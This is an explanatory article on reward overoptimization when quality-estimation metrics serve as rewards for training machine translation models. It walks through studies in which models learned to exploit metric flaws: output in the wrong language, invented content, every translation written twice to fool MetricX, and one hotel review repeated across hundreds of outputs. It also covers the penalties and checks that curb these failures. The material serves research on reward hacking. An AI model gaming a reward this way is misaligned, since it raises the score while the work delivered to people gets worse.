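# Reward overoptimization when quality-estimation metrics guide machine translation

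## What is quality estimation, and how can its score steer a translation model?

Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a machine translation is from the source text and the translation, without a human translation to compare it with. It is useful when human translations are slow or costly to get. More recently, researchers have also used the score as a reward. A translation model produces translations, a QE model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the score can go up while the translations get worse. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) documented this failure and reduced it by penalizing two kinds of error that software can detect.

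### How people and metrics score translations

Automatic scores are designed to match human judgement, which researchers collect in two main ways. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator rates a translation on a continuous scale, typically from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work, because professional translators mark the type and severity of each error, and a formula adds up the marks. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A sentence with one badly mistranslated name and one misplaced comma therefore scores 5.1, and a perfect sentence scores 0. The paper's baseline English–German system averaged 1.42. This evaluation required nine professional translators, which makes it impractical to repeat for every experiment.

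The oldest automatic metrics count overlap with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. If the reference is "The meeting is off", then "The meeting is on" matches three words out of four, while "They have cancelled the meeting" matches only two, though it has the right meaning. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, describe two weaknesses of BLEU. Shuffling the matched phrases hardly changes the score, and a phrase that doesn't match counts the same whether it is a harmless synonym or a disastrous mistake. They also cite an analysis of the 2019 metrics task at WMT, the field's main annual conference, which found that the correlation of almost all automatic metrics with human ratings dropped to zero or below among the top few systems.

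Neural metrics predict the human rating directly. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, which a small network then maps to a score. It is trained on DA or MQM ratings from past WMT evaluations. BLEURT's developers started from the language model BERT, trained it on synthetic data to predict several existing automatic scores, and then tuned it on human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2019. Both metrics still require a reference translation.

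A QE model can have much the same design as a reference-based metric, but without the reference. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes it as a function f(s, t) of a source s and a translation t, trained to approximate the human rating of that pair. He and colleagues mostly used two such models: COMET-QE-DA, trained on direct assessments, and COMET-QE-MQM, the same model fine-tuned on MQM annotations. Reference-based metrics can also be adapted for QE. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in its *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, got QE scores from Google's MetricX by passing in an empty reference, and Finkelstein and colleagues trained a version of MetricX that takes the source in place of the reference.

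Without a reference, a QE model has no example of a correct answer in the right language. The inputs to f(s, t) don't specify which language the user asked for. He and colleagues also note that most open QE models and neural metrics learned from overlapping sets of WMT ratings, so a mistake in one may well appear in the other.

### Why the score makes an attractive reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train a translation model, needs source sentences paired with human translations. Rewards based on BLEU or COMET need them too, because these metrics compare the model's output with a human translation. A QE reward needs only text in the source language. Training the QE model still requires people to rate translations, but rating is easier than translating, and one QE model can serve many projects. Earlier attempts to train translation models directly on human ratings had very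 few ratings, and He et al. mention one from 2018 that had about a thousand.

Training without human translations matters most for languages that have few of them. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) fine-tuned NLLB-200, Meta's open model for 200 languages, to translate from English into 13 languages. The fine-tuning used no target-language text. Its reward averaged the scores of the QE model COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning across languages. All 13 languages improved on chrF++, a variant of chrF, and about 500 source sentences were enough for reliable gains.

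However, the QE model itself learned from parallel text and human ratings, which are scarce for the same languages. A reference-free reward may therefore be least reliable for some of the languages where people most want to use it. Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested their rewards on translations of known relative quality. For Yoruba, COMET-Kiwi's scores correlated with the true order at 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.94 for LaBSE. They attributed the difference to COMET-Kiwi's limited calibration on underrepresented languages.

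### Choosing a translation, or changing the translator

QE reranking uses the score without changing the translation model. The model samples several translations of a sentence, and the system outputs the one with the highest QE score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is similar but uses a reference-based metric. It scores each candidate using the others as references and outputs the one with the highest average score. Reranking N candidates takes N calls to the metric, while MBR decoding takes about N².

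Either method slows down every translation. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, timed both on an English–German test set of 2,999 sentences. Ordinary decoding took 5 minutes, reranking took 183 and MBR decoding took 212. Training the model by reinforcement learning took 288 minutes, but it only had to be done once, and the trained model then translated the test set in 5 minutes.

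Training changes the model's parameters, θ, so that its ordinary output scores higher. He and colleagues state the objective as

maximise over θ: E[ r(x, y) ], where x ∼ D and y ∼ P(y | x; θ)

Here x is a source sentence drawn from a collection D, y is a translation that the model samples for it, and r(x, y) is the QE score. The objective is the average score of the model's own translations. SFT trains the model to imitate human translations, but this objective contains none, so r is the only measure of quality. A model whose score is used this way is called a reward model.

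To pursue the objective, He and colleagues used reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), a method that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, had proposed for language and image models in general. It starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 source sentences.
2. For each sentence, sample 8 candidate translations from the current model at temperature 0.85. (The temperature sets how far sampling strays from the most probable words.)
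3. Score all 8,192 candidates with the QE model and keep the best one for each source.
4. Fine-tune the translation model on the 1,024 winners, as if they were human translations.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated model.

He and colleagues ran 10 rounds for LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. The LLaMA run therefore used only about 10,000 source sentences.

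RAFT is popular partly because it is easy to run. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time, typically keeps four models in memory at once. RAFT runs sampling, scoring and fine-tuning as separate jobs, so it needs only one model in memory at a time. Dong and colleagues also note that RAFT uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the scale of the reward matters little. They hypothesise that this makes RAFT more robust to noise in the reward.

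However, ranking can still select a bad translation. Suppose one sample in a hundred has a defect that the QE model always ranks first. The chance that at least one of 8 candidates has the defect is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The defect is then nearly eight times as common in the fine-tuning batch as in the model's own output, and the next round samples from a model trained on that batch. Rare good translations become more common in the same way when the QE model ranks them first, which is the purpose of the method.

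Minimum risk training is another procedure that comes up repeatedly in this literature. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) brought it to neural translation. The method samples a set of candidate translations, weights the loss of each by the probability the model gives it, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum, called the risk. In the paper's toy example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, and changing the model's probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk from −0.50 to −0.83.

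*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

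### What overoptimization means

These procedures get information about translation quality only through r. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Raising it usually helps at first, because good translations tend to score well. Overoptimization occurs when training goes so far that the proxy keeps rising while quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects it to Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that rewards teachers for test results will get better results, but beyond some point they come from drilling for the test at the expense of teaching.

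A proxy score can also overstate an improvement without causing overoptimization. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Translations that score one point above average are then, on average, half a point better. More selection still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that such simple noise cannot explain a fall in true quality, so if quality falls, the proxy must be wrong in some other way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for cases where raising the proxy lowers the true reward. To distinguish overoptimization from an overstated improvement, a researcher needs a measure of quality other than r, such as human ratings or a metric with different weaknesses.

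### Where the idea came from

Researchers trained translation models on evaluation metrics before neural QE existed. Shen and colleagues used BLEU in 2015, and for some years most "feedback" in translation research was simulated, with BLEU scores against a reference replacing human ratings. Shu and colleagues were early in replacing BLEU with a learned metric, BLEURT, to test whether the model would improve or just learn "to hack the BERT model with meaningless sequences." BLEURT rose by more than 10% in relative terms on all four language pairs, while BLEU fell. Human evaluators tended to favour the new translations on adequacy and coverage, so in this case BLEURT agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did.

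He and colleagues asked the QE version of the question at about the same time as several other groups. In 2023 Gulcehre and colleagues proposed ReST, which, as Finkelstein and colleagues describe it, samples translations, drops those whose QE score is below a threshold, fine-tunes on the rest with more weight on higher scores, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Finkelstein and colleagues sampled 256 translations per source from a fixed teacher model, kept the one that MetricX scored highest, and fine-tuned on the selected translations. For an English–German model already trained on human references, fine-tuning on its own QE-selected output lowered the MQM score, which is based on human annotation, from 1.183 to 1.099, a modest improvement.

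In a 2023 preprint, Ramos and colleagues ran PPO with BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE as the reward, and also used COMET-QE to filter the training data. On filtered English–German data, training with the COMET-QE reward raised five of their six automatic metrics and left the sixth, BLEURT, unchanged. Training on a QE score therefore doesn't always cause overoptimization. When He and colleagues looked for it more broadly, across several QE models, translation models and language pairs, they found it in most of the settings they tried.

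Such training has since become common. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used BLEU, COMET-Kiwi or the sum of the two as its reward. Google trained its TranslateGemma models, released openly in January 2026, with reinforcement learning on a mix of rewards that included two QE models. The weakness remains, though, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases where MetricX fails and links them to reward hacking, or exploiting a reward's flaws, in multilingual translation.

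## What goes wrong when a model is trained to raise the score?

He and colleagues give the example of a heading about whisky, translated from Chinese into English. COMET-QE-DA gave the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five drinking rules not in the source, and 4.58 to a German translation. If RAFT had sampled these three candidates, it would have trained the translation model on the version with the invented rules.

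The version with the extra rules has a length-ratio error, which means it is far too long or too short for its source. The German version is off-target, which means it is not in the requested language. He and colleagues found that these were the two most common patterns among bad translations with high scores. They counted repeated text as a length-ratio error and copied source text as off-target. They also found hallucinations, or content with no basis in the source, which are harder for software to detect.

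### Why a QE model can score such errors highly

The German translation scores high because the QE model isn't given the target language, and the multilingual language model inside it tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. In *ACES*, a collection of 36,476 test cases for translation metrics, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) expected copied source text to score well too, because the source and the "translation" then have the same vector. *Mending the Holes* describes models that learned during training to just repeat the source in some language directions.

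It is less obvious why added text should score well. Each ACES test case pairs a good translation with a bad one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) reran the tests a year later in a second ACES paper. When the bad translation contained an added phrase, COMET-Kiwi passed about 77% of cases, while another QE model, MS-COMET-QE-22, passed only 41%. He et al. used neither model, but the results suggest that QE models vary a lot in how well they detect additions, and that even a fairly good one misses many.

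### The experiment

He et al. trained translation models using three QE models as rewards: COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP. UniTE-MUP can compare a translation with the source, a reference or both, but they gave it only the source. They tested each QE model with two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, on two groups of languages, for 12 settings in total.

The high-resource group was English–German and English–Chinese, and the low-resource group was English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, each translated in both directions. One model learned all four directions in a group, with equal amounts of data for each. SFT used 2 million sentence pairs for the high-resource group and 200,000 for the low-resource group. RAFT then used about 85,000 sentences without translations. The test sets came from WMT22, which was recent enough that the base models were unlikely to have trained on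 them.

The paper tests QE only in training. The QE model ranks candidates inside the RAFT loop, but it doesn't choose among the trained model's outputs at test time. The results therefore don't directly measure the risk of QE reranking.

BLEURT was the main measure of quality, and COMET the second. For the two COMET-QE rewards, He and colleagues also reported chrF.

### How often quality fell

He and colleagues trained models with COMET-QE-DA as the reward and plotted the average reward and BLEURT on development data during training. In three of the four settings, the reward rose while BLEURT fell. In two of these, BLEURT improved at first and then declined, so stopping early could still yield a decent model. In the most severe case, it fell from the start. The slides by He describe a negative linear correlation between reward and BLEURT, meaning that checkpoints with higher rewards produced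 worse translations. Most runs with the other two QE models also showed overoptimization.

The test results are more favourable to plain RAFT. The table gives average BLEURT scores before and after it.

| Base model and language group | After SFT | RAFT with COMET-QE-DA | RAFT with COMET-QE-MQM | RAFT with UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
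| LLaMA-2-7B, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

Average BLEURT rose in eight of the 12 settings, including all six with LLaMA. It fell slightly in one setting and by 7.5 to 20 points in the three low-resource NLLB settings.

The test results look better than the curves partly because He and colleagues chose a checkpoint from each run by its performance on development data. When a run improves before it declines, this can select a checkpoint from before most of the decline. They don't say which metric they used. If it was BLEURT, it is hard to see why a checkpoint 18 points below the starting model would have been chosen, since the earliest checkpoints should still have been close to that model.

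It isn't clear why low-resource NLLB did so badly. He et al. conjecture that the severity depends on factors including the language pairs, the reward model and the SFT model. A weak starting model isn't enough to cause a collapse, because low-resource LLaMA started slightly lower and gained up to 11 points. But NLLB also went through twice as many rounds of training as LLaMA, and its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times as high, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of training it harder.

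Some translation directions got worse even when the average improved. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, high-resource NLLB gained an average of 7.7 BLEURT points, all from translation into English. German to English rose from 52.5 to 71.3 and Chinese to English from 48.4 to 62.3, while English to German fell from 74.8 to 73.4 and English to Chinese from 69.1 to 68.6. He and colleagues suggest that training concentrated on translation into English because it raised the reward quickly. This is another consequence of maximising a single average, though it isn't overoptimization in the strict sense, because average quality rose.

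The problem is not specific to RAFT. When He and colleagues used minimum risk training on high-resource NLLB, with one minus the COMET-QE-MQM score as the loss, the reward again rose while quality declined.

### Why the errors surge late

In the training runs that He and colleagues tracked, length-ratio and off-target errors could stay uncommon through the early and middle rounds and then rise sharply. Repeated selection can produce this pattern.

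Take again the defect that appears in one sample in a hundred and that the QE model always ranks first. As an idealisation, suppose that after each round the model makes the error exactly as often as it appeared in the selected translations. If the error's share is p in one round, its share in the next is then

1 − (1 − p)⁸

The share goes from 1% to about 8%, then 47%, then 99%.

A rarer error takes longer to become visible. Its share of samples grows about eightfold each round while it is small, so an error that starts in one sample in 10,000 reaches 0.6% after two rounds, 5% after three, 34% after four and 96% after five. Someone who checked only the average quality would notice little until near the end.

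The error should spread more slowly in real training, because one round of fine-tuning on 1,024 sentences is unlikely to make the model copy its training batch exactly. If each round closes only a tenth of the gap between the error's share of the model's output and its share of the selected translations, an error that starts at 1% reaches about 11% after five rounds and 41% after ten.

The QE model also doesn't need to favor an error every time for the error to spread. If one of eight candidates contains the error, random selection would pick it one time in eight, and the error spreads if the QE model picks it more often than that. If the QE model picks it one time in four, and the translation model learns to copy the selected candidates, the error's share roughly doubles each round at first, even though the QE model picks a better candidate the other three times. A QE model can therefore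 agree well with human ratings overall and still be a poor reward.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows more generally, in theory, that a generative model trained repeatedly on selected samples of its own output converges to the regions of highest reward. This is desirable if the reward is human preference, as in the title, but a model rewarded with a QE score moves toward whatever the QE model scores highest. For the whisky heading, that could be the invented rules.

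### COMET missed much of the damage

In the low-resource NLLB run with COMET-QE-DA, average COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4 and chrF from 39.5 to 20.7. He et al. inspected the outputs and found severe off-target errors (translations in the wrong language).

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
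| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

English to Ukrainian improved on all three metrics, but the other directions collapsed. COMET fell for two of them, though much less than BLEURT or chrF. The average COMET score rose mostly because of Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET went up by 16.5 points while chrF fell to 10.3.

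In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that good translations into a related but wrong language scored only slightly lower, even though COMET compares each translation with a reference in the right language. They used the same version of COMET as He and colleagues, and scored one system's translations of the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese as if they were all meant to be Russian. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Russian translations averaged 0.853, the Ukrainian ones 0.797 and the Chinese ones 0.536. Fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.463, and empty output scored 0.316.

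Results on the ACES tests are consistent with this. In the wrong-language cases, the bad option is a human translation into a language similar to the requested one, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, and the good option is a machine translation into the right language. In 2023, Amrhein and colleagues reported that chrF scored the good option higher in about 85% of these cases, BLEURT in 77%, and a 2022 version of COMET in 54%, barely better than guessing. COMET-Kiwi did so in about 35%, which is understandable for a QE model because the human translation may well be the better one.

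COMET and the COMET-QE models may be similar enough to share a tendency to overrate off-target output, as He and colleagues suggest. Amrhein and colleagues note that COMET-QE was trained much like an earlier version of COMET. But the problem isn't limited to the COMET family. When UniTE-MUP was the reward for low-resource NLLB, COMET again rose, to 73.5, while BLEURT fell to 39.4. A possible reason is that COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa, while BLEURT uses BERT. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that metrics based on the same language model tend to rise and fall together.

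### BLEURT can fail too

BLEURT has weaknesses too, which Yan and colleagues exposed by training translation models to raise its score. They first trained the models on human translations, then fine-tuned them by minimum risk training, using a different metric each time. When they fine-tuned an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

The model produced the same clumsy German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. A nearly identical review appeared another 386 times, so the two made up more than a third of all output. Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation because BLEURT gives it a high score whatever the reference is. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

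Yan and colleagues traced the review to the English–German training corpus. It contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the translation model to produce, and BLEURT's high scores then reinforced them. They suspect that BLEURT's tolerance of these sentences also comes from its own training data. The failure occurred even though BLEURT compares each translation with a reference.

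The failure depended on the translation direction. For English to Chinese, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 29%, while BLEU fell by 97%. The other metrics fell much less in translation into English. For German to English, for example, BLEU fell by only about 1%.

He and colleagues measured quality with the same version of BLEURT, BLEURT-20, but never trained on it, so their procedure didn't directly reward universal translations. Universal translations would have raised BLEURT scores, so they can't explain the large drops for low-resource NLLB. Increases in BLEURT deserve more caution, especially for translation out of English, where Yan and colleagues found the worst failures.

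chrF is a useful check because a hotel review, or a sentence in the wrong language, usually has little overlap with the reference, and there is no learned model to give it a high score anyway. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking COMET results with chrF or BLEU for this reason, along with software that identifies the output language.

He and colleagues reported chrF for eight settings. In seven of them, plain RAFT moved chrF in the same direction as BLEURT. The exception was low-resource LLaMA with COMET-QE-MQM, where BLEURT rose by 2.9 points and chrF fell by 0.9. The model may have learned to produce good translations worded less like the references, which lowers chrF, or some translations may have got worse in ways that BLEURT did not detect. Human ratings could distinguish these explanations, but the paper's human evaluation covered only the version of RAFT with the penalty, and only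 English and Chinese.

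## How far do penalties and better rewards fix the problem?

He and colleagues left the QE model unchanged and restricted which candidates RAFT could choose. Their version, RAFT+, checks the length and language of every candidate and rules out any that fail either check. For the whisky heading, the length check should reject the version with five invented rules, and the language check should reject the German one. The correct translation would then be chosen despite its lower score.

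### How RAFT+ excludes a candidate

Let |x| and |y| be the lengths of the source and the translation in tokens, the word pieces that the model processes. The condition C(x, y) is true if the ratio |y|/|x| falls outside an interval [L, U], or if a language detector finds a language other than the requested one. The reward becomes

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if C(x, y) is true, and r(x, y) otherwise

He and colleagues set P to −∞. Because P is subtracted from the reward, this would give faulty translations an infinitely high reward. This is a sign error, since they describe the penalty as negative. RAFT only ranks the candidates, so an infinite penalty effectively excludes faulty translations.

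The length check is strict. Its bounds, L and U, cover only the most common 50% of length ratios in the SFT data for each language pair, so about half of the translations the model learned from would fail.

A strict check does little harm as long as one good candidate passes. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of passing, all eight would fail for one source in 256, or about four sources per batch of 1,024. The real figure is probably higher, because candidates for the same source tend to have similar lengths and some sentences need an unusually short or long translation. He and colleagues don't say what happens when all eight fail. In the algorithm as printed, all eight would score minus infinity and the selection step would still return one of them, so a faulty translation could enter the training batch.

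### What the penalty gained

The table gives average BLEURT after RAFT+, with the difference from plain RAFT in brackets.

| Base model and language group | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, high-resource | 70.3 (+0.6) | 70.9 (+0.4) | 70.1 (+0.7) |
| LLaMA-2-7B, low-resource | 69.5 (−0.1) | 64.8 (+3.3) | 69.0 (+0.4) |
| NLLB-200-1.3B, high-resource | 63.1 (+1.4) | 69.4 (+0.5) | 60.5 (−0.5) |
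| NLLB-200-1.3B, low-resource | 65.9 (+24.5) | 65.6 (+13.7) | 65.8 (+26.4) |

The penalty fixed the three low-resource NLLB runs that had collapsed, all of which ended more than 6 points above SFT. In the other nine settings, it changed the result by −0.5 to 3.3 points. RAFT+ beat SFT in 11 of the 12 settings.

chrF supports these results. In all eight settings for which He and colleagues reported it, RAFT+ scored higher than both plain RAFT and SFT, with gains over SFT of 3.3 to 10.8 points. A flaw in BLEURT is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. During training with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT rose steadily in all four settings, while the reward grew much more slowly than under plain RAFT. In one setting the reward even fell as BLEURT rose, perhaps because the starting model's errors had been inflating its score.

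Professional translators also compared LLaMA's output before and after RAFT+. They rated the RAFT+ translation better or equal in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases. A poster by He and colleagues shows that most of these were ties. For English to Chinese, RAFT+ won 24.1% of comparisons, tied 68.4% and lost 7.5%. For Chinese to English, it won 31.4%, tied 55.9% and lost 12.5%. When the translators had a preference, they chose RAFT+ about 76% of the time for English to Chinese and 72% for Chinese to English.

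This is good evidence that QE-based training improved the translations, but little evidence that the penalty helped. The translators compared RAFT+ with SFT rather than with plain RAFT, and they did so for high-resource LLaMA, where plain RAFT had also done well. No human ratings cover the low-resource NLLB runs, where the penalty mattered most.

RAFT+ also needed little data. For low-resource LLaMA, RAFT+ with about 10,000 source sentences improved the model more than continued SFT on up to 3 million extra sentence pairs, even after the same two checks had removed faulty pairs. The extra pairs were mined from the web and may have been of poor quality. He et al. conjecture that the SFT model could already produce good translations and that RAFT+ made them more common. Consistent with this, RAFT+ improved pretrained NLLB models, the larger ones more, but not a 600-million-parameter model trained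 from scratch on 80 million sentence pairs.

### What gets past the checks

With the penalty, high-resource NLLB trained with UniTE-MUP as the reward still ended 0.7 BLEURT points below SFT and slightly below plain RAFT. He et al. suspect that errors unrelated to length or language are the cause. The losses were in translation into English, where German to English fell from 52.5 to 50.3 and Chinese to English from 48.4 to 47.1. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, the same model reached 71.8 and 62.9 in these directions. The choice of QE model changed the average here by 8.9 points, while the penalty never changed it by more than 1.4.

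Hallucinations are the most obvious errors that RAFT+'s length and language checks miss. A translation that replaces one whisky brand with another still has the right length and language, so it passes both. If the QE model scores such translations too highly, RAFT+ will make these errors more common, just as plain RAFT would.

Language detectors also make mistakes, especially for very rare languages, and these do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose the error in the earlier example, which starts at 1% of samples and always ranks first, is output in the wrong language. If the detector misses a random tenth of these errors, their share shrinks by about a fifth each round. But if the tenth it misses is always the same kind, such as output in one closely related language, that kind grows from 0.1% of samples to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and then 98% in successive rounds.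 In that case, the detector delays the collapse by only about one round.

The penalty also worked less well outside RAFT. He and colleagues added a penalty of 1 to minimum risk training, but still struggled to make it converge and got no meaningful improvement. Minimum risk training uses the scores of all the candidates, so it can't discard the bad ones.

### A stronger QE model still needed checks

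In *Mending the Holes*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained translation models with GRPO, using MetricX-24, the leading QE model at WMT in 2024, as the reward. When MetricX-24 was the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

One of their examples is an English sentence about a doorbell company, to be translated into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, MetricX gave −0.66 to an untranslated English paraphrase and −3.70 to a Chinese version with invented details.

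Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice, which the 8-billion-parameter models didn't do. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives all the text as one input. The researchers think the repetition made it treat the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. A length check like the one in RAFT+ would probably have caught this, since the output was about twice as long as it should have been.

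The researchers' remedy, WALAR, adds a language check and a measure of word alignment:

r(x, y) = −25 if the language is wrong, and MetricX(x, y) + 20 · A(x, y′) otherwise

Here y′ is the translation after software masks any passages in other languages. The penalty must be finite because GRPO averages the rewards.

The alignment score A measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual language model turns each word into a vector, and two words form a pair if their vectors are similar enough in context. Precision (P) is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall (R) is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source. A is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

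Suppose a ten-word source and a ten-word translation have nine matching pairs. Precision, recall and A are all 0.9. If the model adds ten invented words that match nothing, precision falls to 0.45 and A to 0.6. The drop in A takes 6 points off the reward, so adding the words increases the reward overall only if it raises the MetricX score by more than 6 points. Leaving words out lowers recall in the same way.

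However, the alignment term also rewarded mixing source words into the translation, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The language detector, GlotLID, often missed such mixtures, so the researchers added a second tool, MaskLID, to find and mask the foreign passages before the other checks.

### When the metrics disagree

The researchers trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual version of Llama 3, with parts of the reward and with all of it. They measured quality with spBLEU, which counts overlapping word pieces, and xCOMET, a newer neural metric in the COMET family. Both metrics compared the output with a reference translation. Output in the wrong language received the lowest xCOMET score. The spBLEU and xCOMET figures below are averages for translation out of seven languages.

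| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check added, xCOMET rose 5 points above the starting model while spBLEU fell 3 points below it. Someone who looked only at xCOMET would have concluded that the language check had solved the problem, and would have preferred this model to the one trained with the full reward. *Mending the Holes* attributes the low spBLEU to added content. Average length can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model's output was even longer. With the full reward, the average length was close to the references' 62.0 tokens.

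Choosing the weight on alignment involves the same conflict. On development data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but lowered xCOMET from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, both scores were lower than at 20. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than xCOMET. They considered it more reliable for rare languages, and training on one neural metric may inflate scores on others. However, a weight of 5 gave most of the spBLEU gain, reaching 18.3, and the highest xCOMET score.

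Human judges compared LLaMAX3-8B before and after WALAR on two difficult language pairs and preferred the trained model more often. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34%, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. As with RAFT+, the comparison was only with the starting model, so it doesn't show how much each check contributed.

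### Mixing several rewards

Other recent systems combine several scores, so that a translation that one score overrates may still do poorly on another. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes training with five. Two come from QE models, MetricX-24 and AutoMQM. AutoMQM is a language model trained to mark errors as MQM annotators do. The third is chrF, measured against translations by Google's Gemini. The other two come from a language model that marks unnatural phrasing and a general reward model for tasks such as reasoning and following instructions. AutoMQM and the model that marks unnatural phrasing assign rewards to particular words, so training can penalize a mistranslated phrase without penalizing the whole sentence.

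The Google team doesn't discuss reward hacking or test the rewards separately, so it isn't clear how much protection the mixture gives. But their human evaluation provides a check on MetricX, which they used to select training data, to reward the model and to test it. MetricX scores improved over the original Gemma 3 in all 55 language pairs. Human MQM ratings of the largest model, on a different test set, improved in seven of ten pairs.

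For English to German, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 for Gemma 3 to 1.19 for TranslateGemma, but the human error score was 2.2 for Gemma 3 and 2.3 for TranslateGemma. For Japanese to English, the human error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because TranslateGemma mistranslated more names, though other kinds of error became rarer. These results don't prove overoptimization, since TranslateGemma also went through SFT on new data. But checks on length and language miss wrong names.

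Some systems use a general language model as the judge. In *DeepTrans* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rates each translation on a 100-point scale. In early experiments, the model attached explanations to its translations, so the reward also checks that the output contains only the translation. The reward in *ExTrans* (2025) combines COMET-Kiwi with DeepSeek-V3's comparison of the output to a stronger model's translation. Newer work still uses simple rules as well. *PEGRL* (2026) assigns a total reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself excessively or fails to stop.

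### Retraining the reward model

All of these rewards stay fixed while the translation model changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained the reward model as well. They wanted to improve Qwen2.5-7B's translations of colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward came from a 72-billion-parameter preference model rather than an off-the-shelf QE metric. They trained it to score translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o above those by Qwen2.5-7B, and it ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly.

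Even so, this reward model failed when it was kept fixed during training. The reward rose throughout, but the translations were worse than after ordinary SFT, and some included content that wasn't in the source. Their length was not significantly abnormal, so a length check might well have missed the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift, saying the reward model had been trained only on the translation model's early output and became less reliable as that output changed.

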